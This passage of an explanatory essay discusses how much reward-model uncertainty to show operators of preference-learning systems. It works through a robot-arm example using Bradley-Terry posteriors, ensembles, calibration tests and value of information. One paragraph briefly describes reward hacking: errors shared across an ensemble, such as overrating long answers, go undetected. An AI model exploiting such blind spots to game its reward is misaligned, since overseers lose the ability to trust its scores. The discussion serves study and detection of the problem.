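# How much uncertainty to show the operators of systems that learn human preferences

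## What a preference model learns and what its operators do

Preference learning is a family of methods for giving autonomous systems goals that nobody has written down. Few people could state exactly what makes a good route through a crowded room or a good answer to a question, but most can show an example, correct a mistake or pick the better of two options. An algorithm then searches for a goal that would explain what they did. It never determines that goal completely, because even two hundred choices fit many different goals. The system therefore acts on a best estimate.

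The operator, the person in charge of such a system, usually sees only its behaviour. An interface could also show how much of the system's goal is still a guess, but researchers disagree about whether, when and to whom it should. The question involves both machine learning and human factors, the study of how people work with machines.

*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) simulates a robot arm carrying a cup of coffee across a cluttered table, past a laptop and a person. Four things matter: how far the arm stays from the laptop, how far it stays from the person, how high it travels above the table, and how upright it holds the cup. The apple, bowl, fork and marker that also lie on the table don't matter, though nothing in the raw data identifies them as irrelevant.

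### From choices to a reward function

Each measurable aspect of behaviour, such as distance to the laptop, is a feature. A reward function is a rule that scores behaviours, higher meaning more wanted, and a common simple version is a weighted sum:

R(path) = w₁ × (distance to laptop) + w₂ × (distance to person) + w₃ × (uprightness) + w₄ × (height above table)

The software measures the features at each point along the path and adds them up, so every path gets a single score. The weights represent the preferences. For example, a negative w₄ keeps the cup low over the table, and if w₂ is twice w₁, a centimetre of extra room for the person is worth two centimetres of extra room for the laptop. A model whose weights come from people's choices, demonstrations, corrections or ratings is a learned preference model.

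*Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024) says that people cannot reliably score paths directly. Comparing two paths is easier, but each answer, "A" or "B", gives the algorithm only one bit of information (*Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, 2020).

To learn from such answers the algorithm needs an assumption about how choices depend on scores. The usual one goes back to the statisticians Bradley and Terry, who published it in 1952, and *Reward Learning with Trees* (2022) is one of many works that adapt it to pairs of robot paths:

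P(person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R(A) − R(B)))

This is the logistic function of the difference in reward. Equal rewards give a 50% chance of choosing A, a one-point lead for A gives 73%, and a three-point lead gives 95%. So the formula allows for mistaken choices, and makes them more likely when the two paths have similar rewards. Many versions multiply the difference by a number that sets how consistently the person chooses.

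The system learns the weights by using the formula in reverse, inferring them from the operator's choices. Suppose path A scores 4 for clearance from the laptop and 2 for clearance from the person, path B scores 2 and 3, and the paths are otherwise alike. One candidate reward function gives both features a weight of 1. Path A then totals 6 and path B totals 5, which gives the operator a 27% chance of picking B. A second candidate weights the laptop at 0.5 and the person at 2, so the totals are 6 and 7 and the chance of B is 73%. If the operator picks B, the second candidate's probability relative to the first rises by a factor of about 2.7. After many such answers, each candidate has a probability, and together these probabilities form the posterior. Reward uncertainty is how much doubt remains about which candidate is right.

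Uprightness did not affect that sum, because the formula uses only the difference between the two paths and both held the cup the same way. A thousand more choices of that kind would leave the weight on uprightness as uncertain as it was at the start. Preference models therefore tend to have some weights that are well settled and others that the choices have barely changed.

Demonstrations produce the same gap in another way. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a teacher who concentrates on keeping the cup upright and avoiding collisions, and who passes the laptop at a different distance each time. The recordings fit a teacher who doesn't care about the laptop just as well as one who cares but had no attention to spare. The model gives each feature its own attention parameter, and when that parameter is near zero, every possible weight for the feature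 explains the data equally well. A feature like this one, which matters to the person but which their teaching left unclear, is underspecified.

A worse problem is misspecification, where none of the reward functions the system considers is right. For example, the person may mind coffee passing over their papers, but no feature measures that. Or the first few centimetres of clearance may matter enormously and the rest hardly at all, which a plain weighted sum of distances cannot express. The posterior does not reveal misspecification by itself, and more answers can make it narrower around a wrong reward function.

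Developers tune language models on the same principle, using a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. People read two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers fit a reward function to those picks, commonly with the Bradley-Terry formula, and then train the language model to write answers that score well. *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI* (Sanneman, Tucker and Shah, 2023) cites this use as one reason to study how people understand reward functions. The arm has four weights with plain names, which a display could show as four bars, but the reward function for a language model is usually a large neural network with no such list. *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (Sanneman and Shah, 2021) notes that showing a reward function directly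 may be infeasible when people cannot interpret its features.

### Four jobs, four uses for a warning

Suppose the arm's screen shows the message "unsure how much distance to the laptop matters". How useful this message is depends on what the reader can do next. A text from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES) divides supervising machines into planning, programming, monitoring, diagnosing, intervening and learning from experience. For systems that learn preferences, it helps to regroup these into four jobs, which one person may hold at different times.

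Someone who is teaching the arm can act on the message at once, because it shows what the arm still needs to be taught. They can give another demonstration that takes the laptop into account, or choose between two paths that differ mainly in their distance from it. The evidence is also most direct for teaching, since Merker and colleagues showed people exactly this kind of statement in both of their studies.

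During live supervision, however, the arm may cross the table in a few seconds. In that time the supervisor can watch more closely, slow the arm, stop it or take over, but cannot repair the reward function. A warning is useless if it arrives when the cup is already over the keyboard. The US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a committee report written largely with military operations in mind, describes a more extreme case: "on-the-loop" oversight of very fast systems, where nobody expects a person to step in before an error happens. The person can only switch the system off or change its behaviour for the next time.

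An operator who approves single actions sees the planned path while the arm waits, and can accept it, refuse it or ask for another. *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency* (Bhatt, Antorán and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar arrangement in medicine, where a hypothetical cancer-diagnosis system refers a case to a doctor whenever it estimates its chance of error at above 5%. If the system underestimates its accuracy, doctors spend scarce time on cases it had right, and if it overestimates its accuracy, wrong diagnoses go through. The doctor doesn't know whether the patient has cancer, but an operator approving a path past their own laptop knows, at least roughly, whether they mind, so they can often resolve the uncertainty on the spot. They lose that advantage when the laptop belongs to somebody else.

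An auditor works without time pressure and has no single action to decide on. Bhatt and colleagues include hospital review boards among the people their hypothetical system serves, and they describe how high uncertainty can reveal a group that the training data under-represent, such as younger patients. An auditor of the coffee arm might similarly find that the model is unsure whenever the person sits on the left, because the person sat on the right in every lesson. The remedy could be more lessons or a rule against running the arm in that arrangement. The auditor can also compare past warnings with what happened afterwards to find out whether the warnings deserve attention.

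### Workload, situation awareness and transparency

Human factors researchers use three concepts to describe how a display affects its reader. Mental workload, in the definition Sanneman and colleagues use, is the relationship between the mental resources a task demands and those the person has available. Hart and Staveland (1988), in *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)*, define workload more broadly, as the burden on a human operator of reaching a particular level of performance. Under their definition, two operators may perform equally well while one is close to exhaustion, so good performance isn't enough to show that a display is acceptable. Hart and Staveland also observe that people who believe they are overloaded may start dropping tasks even when the objective demands are low.

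The questionnaire they developed, NASA-TLX, asks people to rate a task they have just done on six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance. In the original procedure, each person also compares all fifteen pairs of scales and picks the one in each pair that is closer to what workload means to them. These choices set the weights for the overall score, a weighted average, so the procedure is itself a small preference model. Many researchers skip the weighting. In *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later*, Hart (2006) surveyed 550 studies, 29 of which compared this short version with the full one. Some found the short version more sensitive, some less, and some equally sensitive, so Hart concluded that "it seems you can take your pick". *Investigating the Task Load* (2025) favours the full version because it is more informative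 and the burden on participants is reasonable.

The scale has no agreed threshold above which workload is too high, and Hart thought a useful one was a long way off. It can show that one display creates more workload for an operator than another, but someone must judge separately whether the operator can manage the higher workload.

Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is going on around them. The engineer Mica Endsley divides it into three levels: perceiving the elements of a situation, understanding what they mean, and projecting what will happen next. The supervisor of the coffee arm perceives that the cup is ten centimetres from the laptop, understands that the arm has no settled preference about laptops, and projects that the cup will be over the keyboard in two seconds. The National Academies committee cites a meta-analysis by Endsley that found 47 studies in which situation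 awareness predicted performance. The relation between situation awareness and workload is much less clear. Hart's survey found positive correlations, negative correlations and no correlation, so a designer cannot assume that better-informed operators have a lower or higher workload.

A system is transparent to the extent that its interface shows its aims, reasoning and expected results. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, a US Army report by Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), sorts this information into three levels modelled on Endsley's levels of situation awareness. The first level covers the system's current state, goals and proposed actions. The second covers its reasons and constraints, and the third covers its predictions and their uncertainty.

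Uncertainty enters that scheme only at the third level. The machine's goal is at the first level, as a known fact that the operator needs to see. The National Academies committee lists more sources of doubt, namely the data, their interpretation, the forecast, and whether a chosen action will bring about the desired outcome, but the committee also takes the desired outcome as known. For the coffee arm, the desired outcome is uncertain. Results from displays built on these schemes can therefore inform a display of reward uncertainty only by analogy.

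Transparency should improve reliance, meaning how far a person follows the system's output. Reliance is appropriate when they follow right outputs and reject wrong ones. They can fail by accepting a bad path (misuse) or overriding a good one (disuse). Chen and colleagues stress that a transparent interface need not raise trust. If the system is unreliable, seeing more of it ought to lower trust.

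### The case for showing uncertainty and the case against

One argument for showing uncertainty is that operators cannot see it in how the arm moves. An arm with a well-taught weight on uprightness and an arbitrary weight on the laptop moves as smoothly as one with both weights right. An operator who sees it keep the cup level run after run has good reason to trust it near the laptop too. Bhatt and colleagues argue more generally that people who treat all of a model's outputs alike will rely on it too much where it is weak and too little where it is strong, and that an explanation of its behaviour may not reveal that it lacks the knowledge for the task. According to Chen and colleagues, operators who trust a machine too much miss problems it did not flag and follow it even when there are signs that it is wrong.

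Hiding uncertainty causes a second problem when the reward is learned, because the operator is often the only source of the missing information. Sanneman and Shah argue that people who can see the gaps in a robot's picture of their preferences will teach it faster and better. Their paper proposes an experiment and reports no results, but the reasoning is hard to fault, since people can't set out to correct a gap they don't know about. The problem is worse when a system keeps learning, because the operator's understanding of how it behaves goes out of date.

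*Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) offers mostly reassuring evidence for designers who worry that admitting doubt will make a system less credible. Giving a range instead of a single figure does not generally reduce trust in the people who communicate it, except possibly when the range is very wide. That research concerns scientists addressing the public, which is a different situation from a system showing uncertainty to its operator.

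The opposing argument is that operators have limited attention. Every item on a screen competes for it with the other items and with the task itself. Sanneman and colleagues warn that someone who gets too much information may process only part of it, or none. While a supervisor reads about the laptop, they aren't watching the cup. Confidence figures can also slow decisions. The National Academies committee cites a 1990 study by Selcon in which people took longer to decide when the system's stated confidence was high, which is presumably when its designers wanted them to agree quickly.

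People may also misunderstand the uncertainty they are shown. In a 2010 survey that Bhatt and colleagues cite, 20% of German and American participants could not say which of 1%, 5% and 10% was the biggest risk of getting a disease. Experts can respond badly to uncertainty too. Bhatt and colleagues imagine doctors who see 95% confidence intervals around a predicted cancer stage, find that the intervals for many healthy patients extend into early-stage disease, and override the model every time. Even if the intervals were correct, showing them would have led the doctors to ignore a useful system.

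Much of this dispute is about timing. The committee credits Miller with the view that people in demanding military settings will be too overloaded to evaluate an AI system as it runs, so transparency has to come beforehand, in training and briefings, or afterwards, in reviews. This argument applies most to the live supervisor and gives no reason to hide anything from a teacher or an auditor. The person approving single actions falls somewhere between, depending on how long the arm can wait and how many approvals are queued.

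Extra time helps less with misreading, since an auditor with plenty of time can still misunderstand a probability. It does nothing to fix a bad estimate. Bhatt and colleagues treat calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the stated thing proves true, as a precondition for showing uncertainty, because a badly calibrated display gives its reader false information. An operator who is told that the laptop weight is "90% certain", when such statements are right only half the time, would have been better off being shown nothing.

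## Estimating how unsure the model is, and testing the estimate

Suppose the coffee arm can reach the far side of the table by a fast route that passes the laptop or a slow route that goes round it. The slow route has a reward of 0. The fast route gains 1 for speed and loses w for passing the laptop, so its reward is 1 − w, and the software must infer w from the operator's choices. To keep the arithmetic short, assume w can be only 0 (the operator doesn't mind), 1 (passing the laptop exactly cancels the gain from speed) or 3 (the operator minds a great deal). The software starts by treating all three values as equally likely.

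### From one answer to a posterior

The operator watches both routes and picks the slow one. The Bradley-Terry formula gives the chance of that pick under each candidate. The software multiplies each chance by the candidate's starting probability, then divides each product by their total so that the three results add up to 1.

| Candidate w | Reward of fast route | Chance of picking slow | Probability before | Probability after |
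|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| 3 | −2 | 0.88 | 0.33 | 0.53 |

After one answer, w = 3 is the most probable value, but considerable uncertainty remains. A second slow pick would raise its probability to 0.71, and five in a row would raise it to 0.94.

An interface could use the last column to report a 53% chance that the laptop matters a great deal, or a 67% chance that the operator would pick the slow route next time. The 67% is the average of the three chances of picking that route, weighted by the posterior. Nobody can look up the true w, so no test can check the 53% directly, but we can check forecasts like the 67% against the operator's next few choices.

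After so few answers, a display of uncertainty mostly reflects the starting probabilities the designer chose. If the designer had begun with an 80% chance that operators don't mind about laptops, and 10% for each of the other candidates, w = 0 would still have been the most likely candidate after the same slow pick, at 61%.

The method dates to 2007, when Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed treating an expert's actions as evidence about a reward function. They gave an example with four states in which at least three kinds of reward function explained the same behaviour, and argued that only a probability distribution could represent this. In their formula, an action is more likely the more reward the expert can expect after it, and a number α sets how reliably the expert picks good actions. They also assumed that the expert is pursuing reward, not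 exploring, and chooses actions in the same way throughout. A teacher who plays with the arm to see what it does, or who changes their mind halfway through, breaks these assumptions, and the posterior would not show it.

The real arm has four weights, each of which can take any value, so the software cannot list every candidate set of weights and samples them instead. A sampler starts from one set and proposes a small random step. It always takes a step towards more probable weights and sometimes takes one towards less probable weights. After many steps, the sets of weights it has visited are distributed like the posterior, so the software can work out probabilities by counting them. If 700 of 1,000 samples favour the slow route, the slow route has a 70% chance of being better. *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) used a sampler of this kind to learn what people want from delivery and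 tabletop robots.

Sampling used to be slow because each candidate reward function required solving a new planning problem to find how an expert with those preferences would behave. According to Brown's *Leveraging Human Input to Enable Robust AI Systems*, earlier methods took days on tasks that a robot learns from images. Brown's group cut this to a few minutes by first learning a compact description of the images and then using people's choices between pairs of recorded paths. An interface that updates after every answer needs that sort of speed.

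Ramachandran and Amir also proved that a system does best on average over the posterior by doing whatever is best for the mean reward function. The mean of w is 1.33 before the operator's answer and 1.90 after it. Both are above 1, so the arm takes the slow route either way. It would move exactly the same way if the software were certain that w was 1.90, so operators can't see the uncertainty by watching the arm.

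### Estimates for neural networks

A neural network may have billions of internal weights, and sampling all of them is impractical. The ordinary reward model for a language model gives one number per answer. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* that it gives no estimate of uncertainty, so engineers have to add one.

The most common way to estimate a model's uncertainty is to train several networks, called an ensemble, on the same choices from different random starting points and measure how much they disagree. The networks should agree where the choices determine the reward. Elsewhere, their different starting points lead them to different scores. Dropout, a version that takes less computation, runs one network many times with some of its units randomly switched off and treats the runs as an ensemble.

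Another approach leaves the language model fixed, treats its internal description of an answer as a list of features, and computes a posterior only for the weights on those features. This is the coffee calculation with thousands of features. The uncertainty for an answer with features z is √(zᵀH⁻¹z), where H is a matrix that adds up, over all the training pairs, how the two answers in each pair differed. If the two answers in a pair never differ in some respect, the training pairs add nothing to H in that direction, and the uncertainty there stays large. In the coffee example, the weight on uprightness stayed uncertain because both paths in every pair held the cup the same way.

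Ensembles are usually small, so their disagreement is a rough measure of uncertainty. Hahami and colleagues calculate that a variance estimated from five members has a typical error of about 71%. If the true variance in the reward gap between two routes is 0.43, estimates from five networks would often fall anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.7. Retraining the networks could therefore reverse which of two comparisons looks more doubtful to an operator. With twenty members, the same formula gives an error of about 32%.

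*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) describes a way to estimate uncertainty without training several networks. The method keeps a bell-shaped posterior over 200 numbers that stand in for the network's weights, and updates it after each answer. On twelve simulated control tasks with 60 questions each, it ran about five times as fast as an ensemble of five networks and predicted choices at least as well. But the posterior has only one peak, and Zhou and Biyik, who designed the method for a single person's preferences, say it may not suit a group whose members want different things.

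For language models, the broadest comparison is *RewardUQ* (2026), which tests dropout, the fixed-features method and two kinds of ensemble on the same data. No method is best in every case, and the choice of starting model matters more than the choice of method. Methods that keep the language model fixed do much better when that model has already been trained to judge answers. *RewardUQ* also shows how much the width of a displayed interval depends on the designer, who chooses the multiplier applied to the estimated spread. The multiplier is 2 for dropout and one of the ensembles, but 0.5 for the fixed-features method.

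Agreement among the members of an ensemble is also weaker evidence than it looks, because they learn from the same choices and often share the same underlying language model. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) splits each member's error into a part that all members share and a part of its own. Disagreement reflects only the second part. If every member overrates long answers by the same amount, that error produces no disagreement, and the paper proves that this kind of error cannot be detected from the scores without outside evidence or further assumptions. For a sense of scale, *Wrong Together* (2026) found that 58% of the variance in the errors was common to all the models in a neighbouring field, where language models stand in for human respondents.

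### Why a single reward has no error bar

An error bar on a single route's reward is not meaningful on its own, because the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards. If the software adds 100 to the reward of every route, every predicted choice stays the same, so no number of answers could establish whether the fast route is worth −2 or 98. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) reports that training language reward models on pairs likewise leaves the absolute scale unconstrained.

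This causes a problem in an ensemble. If one network scores the fast route 1.0 and the slow route 1.8, and another scores them 101.0 and 101.8, both predict the same preference, because each scores the slow route 0.8 higher. Yet their scores for the fast route differ by 100, so an error bar built from those scores would be very wide. *RewardUQ* adds a penalty during training that pulls the sum of the two rewards in each pair towards zero, and calls this step crucial and often overlooked.

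Separate error bars can mislead even after the stray constant is removed. For example, two routes that both pass the laptop might have rewards of 1 − w and 1.5 − w, the second being slightly quicker. The second is better by 0.5 whatever w is, because the same unknown penalty is subtracted from both. But if w can be anywhere from 0 to 3, the first reward lies between −2 and 1 and the second between −1.5 and 1.5. These ranges mostly overlap, so an operator who saw only the error bars would think the routes were about equally good. *RewardUQ* counts a prediction as confident only if the two intervals don't overlap, so it would count this one as uncertain.

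The remedy is for the software to calculate the difference between the two routes' scores under each sampled reward function, then display the spread of those differences or how often each route scores higher. With more than two routes, it can count how often each scores highest. *Wrong Together* provides evidence that points the same way, although it concerns simulated respondents and not rewards. Disagreement among models was better at identifying wrong estimates of differences than wrong estimates of absolute levels. The chance that a wrong estimate showed more disagreement than a right one was 0.87 for differences and 0.16 lower for levels, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

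Weights need similar care, because only their relative sizes have a clear meaning. If every weight doubles and the number that sets the operator's consistency halves, the predicted choices stay the same. Tung and colleagues address this by limiting the length of the weight vector to 1. An operator can make sense of "the laptop matters three times as much as the time saved", but not of "laptop: 3" on its own.

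The rule that constants are harmless has one exception, which is systems that let people rank their priorities ("price first, then cleanliness") instead of comparing options. *Provably Efficient Personalized Multi-Objective Bandits with Proactive Conversational Queries* (Cao, Shi and Shroff, 2026) shows that such rankings leave an unknown constant in the weights, where it can change the decision. Suppose one hotel scores 0.8 for price and 0 for cleanliness, and another scores 0.5 for both. With a weight of 1 for price and 0 for cleanliness, the first hotel wins by 0.8 to 0.5. Adding 2 to both weights keeps the gap between them the same, but the second hotel now wins by 2.5 to 2.4. A system that learns only from stated priorities can keep making this mistake no matter how many it receives, so it also needs some reactions to actual hotels.

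### Four reasons to be unsure

"Unsure" on a screen could mean that the operator has answered too few questions, that their answers are inconsistent, that several people disagree, or that the software lacks a feature it needs. These call for different responses, and the operator can't always tell them apart from the posterior. The table applies the coffee calculation to one case of each.

| What is really going on | Slow picks / fast picks | w = 0 | w = 1 | w = 3 |
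|---|---|---|---|---|
| One operator has answered once | 1 / 0 | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.53 |
| One operator finds the routes equally good | 10 / 10 | 0.08 | 0.92 | under 0.01 |
| Two people share the arm, one with w = 0 and one with w = 3 | 12 / 8 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| One operator minds coffee over their papers, and not the laptop | 18 / 2 | under 0.01 | under 0.01 | over 0.99 |

Too few answers leave a wide posterior. More answers will narrow it if they compare routes that differ in the doubtful feature. Statisticians call this lack of knowledge epistemic uncertainty, and it is the only one of the four that the posterior shows directly.

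By contrast, when an operator finds the routes equally good, the software has correctly estimated w = 1 after twenty answers, but the operator still has a 50% chance of picking either route next. This randomness in the answers is called aleatoric uncertainty, and asking more questions won't reduce it. A display that requested more teaching after every 50% forecast would bother this operator unnecessarily. It should instead show that either route will do.

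An operator's inconsistency does more harm when the software underestimates it. If the operator is less consistent than the software assumes, the software gives each answer too much weight and the posterior narrows too fast.

When two people share the arm, the software reaches 98% confidence in a value that is wrong for both of them. In the table, the person who doesn't mind took the fast route seven times out of ten, and the person who minds took the slow route nine times out of ten, roughly as the formula predicts for each. Mixed together, their answers look like those of one person who is indifferent between the routes. Zhou and Biyik had a similar problem with real data. When they trained on answers from a crowd, none of the five methods they compared predicted the choices well.

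Keeping a record of who gave each answer helps. *Labels have Human Values* (2026) groups judgements by the values behind them and learns a separate level of consistency for each group. A model can also predict how people would split, with an output such as "six in ten people would prefer this". Language models used as judges don't do this well by default. *Evaluating Human-LLM Alignment on Visualization Preference* (2026) compared leading models with a human panel on 24 pairs and found that the models gave firm verdicts where people disagreed. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) proposes training such judges on a score that is best when the stated probability matches the actual split.

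### Narrow and wrong

The last row of the table, a case of misspecification, is the dangerous one. In all twenty lessons, the operator's papers lay beside the laptop. The operator doesn't care about the laptop but would hate to get coffee on the papers, which carries a penalty of 3. The software has no feature for papers, so it attributes the operator's avoidance to the laptop and assigns 99.9% probability to w = 3.

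This does no harm while the papers stay where they are, because avoiding the laptop also avoids the papers. Then the operator moves the papers to the other side of the table, under the slow route. The true reward is now 1 for the fast route and −3 for the slow route, so the operator would choose the slow route only about 2% of the time. The software still predicts 88%, so it sends the cup over the papers, and the display shows the preference as well settled.

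More answers from the old arrangement would not have helped, because Bayes' rule only redistributes probability among the existing candidates, and none of them accounts for papers. An ensemble would not have helped either, since none of its members has any information about papers. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning* (Tung, Hayes and Roncone, 2025), an earlier version of *CRED*, explicitly assumes that the features are known to the robot, as does much work on reward learning. Brown lists other uncertainties that a posterior over rewards does not cover, including how the world responds to the robot's actions (the arm may have learned exactly what its operator wants and still drop the cup) and how rational the person is.

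A narrow posterior shows only that the answers clearly favour some of the reward functions the designers thought of over the others. Labelling that result "confident" in the interface overstates it. The operator is often best placed to notice this, because they can see the papers and might object if the display said that the arm was avoiding the laptop. Underspecified features are easier to find because the software at least measures them.

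### Testing the estimate on held-out choices

A tester can compare a posterior with the true weights only in a simulation. Ramachandran and Amir did this for a world of 16 states by plotting sampled rewards against the rewards that had actually produced the same behaviour. With a human operator, the tester has to use the operator's choices instead. The software holds out some of the operator's answers during learning, then predicts each one. The tester groups the predictions by stated probability and counts how often the operator picked the route the software favoured. Here are invented results for 100 held-out choices.

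| Average stated chance | Number of choices | Operator picked the favoured route | Observed share | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 40 | 22 | 55% | 0 points |
| 70% | 30 | 18 | 60% | 10 points |
| 90% | 30 | 21 | 70% | 20 points |

The usual summary is the expected calibration error, which averages the gaps, weighting each by its share of the choices: 0.4 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.20 = 0.09. The gaps are all at the confident end, where the operator is most likely to stop checking. Predictions displayed at 90% are wrong three times in ten, even though the average of 0.09 looks respectable.

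*RewardUQ* reports calibration errors mostly below 0.10 for its language-model methods, which is no better than this table guarantees. It also scores the upper and lower limits that each method puts on a preference, and finds errors typically below 0.04. But this score penalises a limit only when the observed share falls outside it, so an interval from 0 to 100% would get a perfect score.

Some reward models do far worse, and some do better. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) measured an error of 26.7% for a baseline model, 10.6% for a model that predicts probabilities for a scale of quality grades, and 5.2% for a version with further training. *WildReward* (2026), which learns from ordinary conversations with users, reports an average gap of under 3% after rescaling. These papers used different test questions and groupings, so their figures can't be compared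 directly between papers. For simulated robots, Zhou and Biyik's method had the lowest calibration error of the five they compared, but they measured it on one task, with answers that a program generated from the Bradley-Terry formula. Real operators are unlikely to follow the formula so closely.

*Know What You Don't Know* (2025) describes another weakness of calibration error, which is that a system can score a perfect zero by giving the same probability every time. In the table, the operator picked the favoured route 61 times out of 100, so a display fixed at "61%" would have no calibration error but would be useless as a warning. The Brier score is a useful second measure. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the operator picked the favoured route and 0 if not. Lower scores are better. With its varying probabilities,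 the system in the table scores 0.249, which is slightly better than stating 50% every time (0.250) but worse than stating 61% every time (0.238).

*Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) also shows how pooling results can hide errors that cancel out. For the coffee arm, predictions of 70% might come true 90% of the time when the person sits on the right and 50% of the time when they sit on the left. The pooled rate could still be 70%, exactly as predicted. A tester should split the results by any circumstance that could plausibly matter, as far as the number of choices allows.

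Thies and colleagues also prove that good calibration on pairs doesn't guarantee good calibration on longer rankings. In one example, all six orders of three items are equally likely, but the model gives a probability of one third to each of two opposite orders and one twelfth to each of the others. It correctly gives 50% for every pair, but the wrong probability for every full ranking. So if the interface ranks three routes, the test has to use rankings of three. When they examined reward models on a public benchmark, calibration correlated closely with accuracy, though least so for mathematics and for following precise instructions. A model's place on an accuracy leaderboard is therefore some guide to its calibration, but its calibration still has to be tested.

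With small samples, even a perfectly calibrated system will show gaps by chance. In the table, a true 90% would produce 21 or fewer hits out of 30 only about once in 500 tries, so that failure is real. A true 70% would produce 18 or fewer about once in six tries, so the gap in the middle row could easily be chance. *Evaluating Human-LLM Alignment on Visualization Preference* handles this problem well. It had only ten votes on each pair, so it simulated a perfectly calibrated predictor 2,000 times and compared the models' error with the error from chance alone, instead of with zero. The models' agreement with the panel was still off by about four times as much.

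The choice of test questions matters as much as their number. Many systems select the questions whose answers are expected to improve the model most, and these tend to be the ones where the outcome is most in doubt. A test on those alone would contain few confident predictions to check, so some of the questions should be chosen at random. The faulty model from the last row of the earlier table would pass easily if the papers lay beside the laptop in every held-out choice, because its 88% prediction for the slow route matches how often the operator picks it. To have a chance of exposing a missing feature, the tester has to hold out whole arrangements of objects on the table, with objects in places where they never stood during teaching.

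### What to do when the estimate fails

If the probabilities are too extreme but in the right order, rescaling may be enough. The simplest method, temperature scaling, divides every reward gap by one number before turning it into a probability. Dividing by 2.5 turns the stated 90%, 70% and 55% in the test into about 71%, 58% and 52%, close to the observed 70%, 60% and 55%. Platt scaling adds an offset. Isotonic regression, which fits any rising series of steps, is more flexible but needs more data. The tester needs one set of choices to fit any of these corrections and another to check it. *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals* (2026) fitted the temperature on 11,026 pairs and tested it on 11,535 others.

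For a system that computes a posterior, a temperature of 2.5 also suggests that the operator is much less consistent than the software assumed. Correcting only the displayed forecast would leave the posterior too narrow, so the software should recompute the posterior as well. In the coffee example, five slow picks in a row gave w = 3 a probability of 94%. Dividing the reward gaps by 2.5 lowers that probability to 79%.

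*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* warns that a single rescaling correction may not fit every kind of question, and that it goes out of date as the language model trains against the reward model and its answers change. The same applies to an arm that keeps learning, so its designers would have to repeat the test after substantial updates. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) studied models that score each step of a worked solution, and found that temperature scaling, isotonic regression and a third method all helped little. A model built to estimate its own uncertainty did better, with a Brier score of 0.123 against 0.167 for a competing method.

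Better data can help too. Hahami and colleagues note that standard training damages calibration by treating a 51% preference and a 99% preference as the same answer. Letting people say "slightly better" or "much better" keeps some information about how strong their preference is, and training on the Brier score uses it.

Rescaling can't fix an estimate that is wrong because the model leaves out a person or a feature. If the forecasts go wrong only when two people share the arm, the system needs a separate model for each person. If they go wrong when the papers move, it needs a feature for the papers. If predictions of 90% come true no more often than predictions of 55%, the percentages don't help the operator tell which cases are doubtful, and the interface shouldn't show them. It can still show facts that the operator can rely on without calibration, such as how many times they have compared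 routes that differ in their distance from the laptop.

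## Deciding when uncertainty is worth the operator's attention

An estimate can be well calibrated and still not be worth showing. After the operator's first answer in the coffee example, the software assigns probabilities of 0.16, 0.30 and 0.53 to laptop weights of 0, 1 and 3. It could truthfully report that the laptop's importance is very uncertain, but whether that report is worth showing depends on what the arm or the operator would do differently as a result.

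The software should show its uncertainty, or ask about it, only if the answer could change what someone does and the expected gain from that change outweighs the interruption. Decision theorists call this expected gain the value of information.

### What an answer is worth

The slow route has a reward of 0 and the fast route has a reward of 1 − w, so the expected reward of the fast route is:

0.16 × 1 + 0.30 × 0 + 0.53 × (−2) = −0.90

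The arm therefore takes the slow route. This is a mistake only if w is 0, which has probability 0.16, and then the operator misses out on a reward of 1, so the expected loss is 0.16. Even an operator who could state w exactly would improve the expected result by only 0.16, because the arm would still take the slow route at the other two values.

A reward of 1 equals the value of the time the fast route saves. If the fast route saves ten seconds, a perfect answer is worth 1.6 seconds, which is probably less time than the operator needs to read the question.

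Real answers are noisy, which makes them worth less. Suppose the arm asks the operator to choose between the same two routes again.

| Operator's next pick | Chance | Posterior for w = 0, 1, 3 | Expected reward of fast route | Arm's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 67% | 0.07, 0.23, 0.71 | −1.35 | Slow |
| Fast | 33% | 0.36, 0.45, 0.19 | −0.02 | Slow |

The arm takes the slow route whatever the operator picks, so for this decision the question is worth nothing.

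The spread of the posterior is a poor guide to when uncertainty is worth the operator's attention. After the operator picks the fast route, the probabilities are about as spread out as before, but the two routes are almost tied. There is a 51% chance that the operator will pick the fast route again, which would raise its expected reward to 0.42 and change the arm's choice. The next answer is now worth about 0.2.

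Two questions can therefore be worth asking when one is not, but software that looks only one question ahead would never ask the first. Under the original posterior, the operator has a 17% chance of picking the fast route twice in a row, so a plan to ask twice is worth 0.17 × 0.42, or about 0.07. The arm can skip the second question if the first answer is "slow", so it would ask 1.33 questions on average, and the plan is worthwhile if the burden of each question is less than about 0.05.

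All these values are for a single trip. If the arm will cross the same table a hundred times, a perfect answer is worth up to 16, or 160 seconds of the operator's time. So a question that would be a nuisance during one delivery may be worth asking in a teaching session.

The calculation also depends on the posterior being right. In the earlier case where the operator minded coffee being carried over their papers, the software assigned a probability of over 99% to w being 3. It would have calculated the value of an answer as less than 0.01 while sending the cup over the papers.

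### What a question costs

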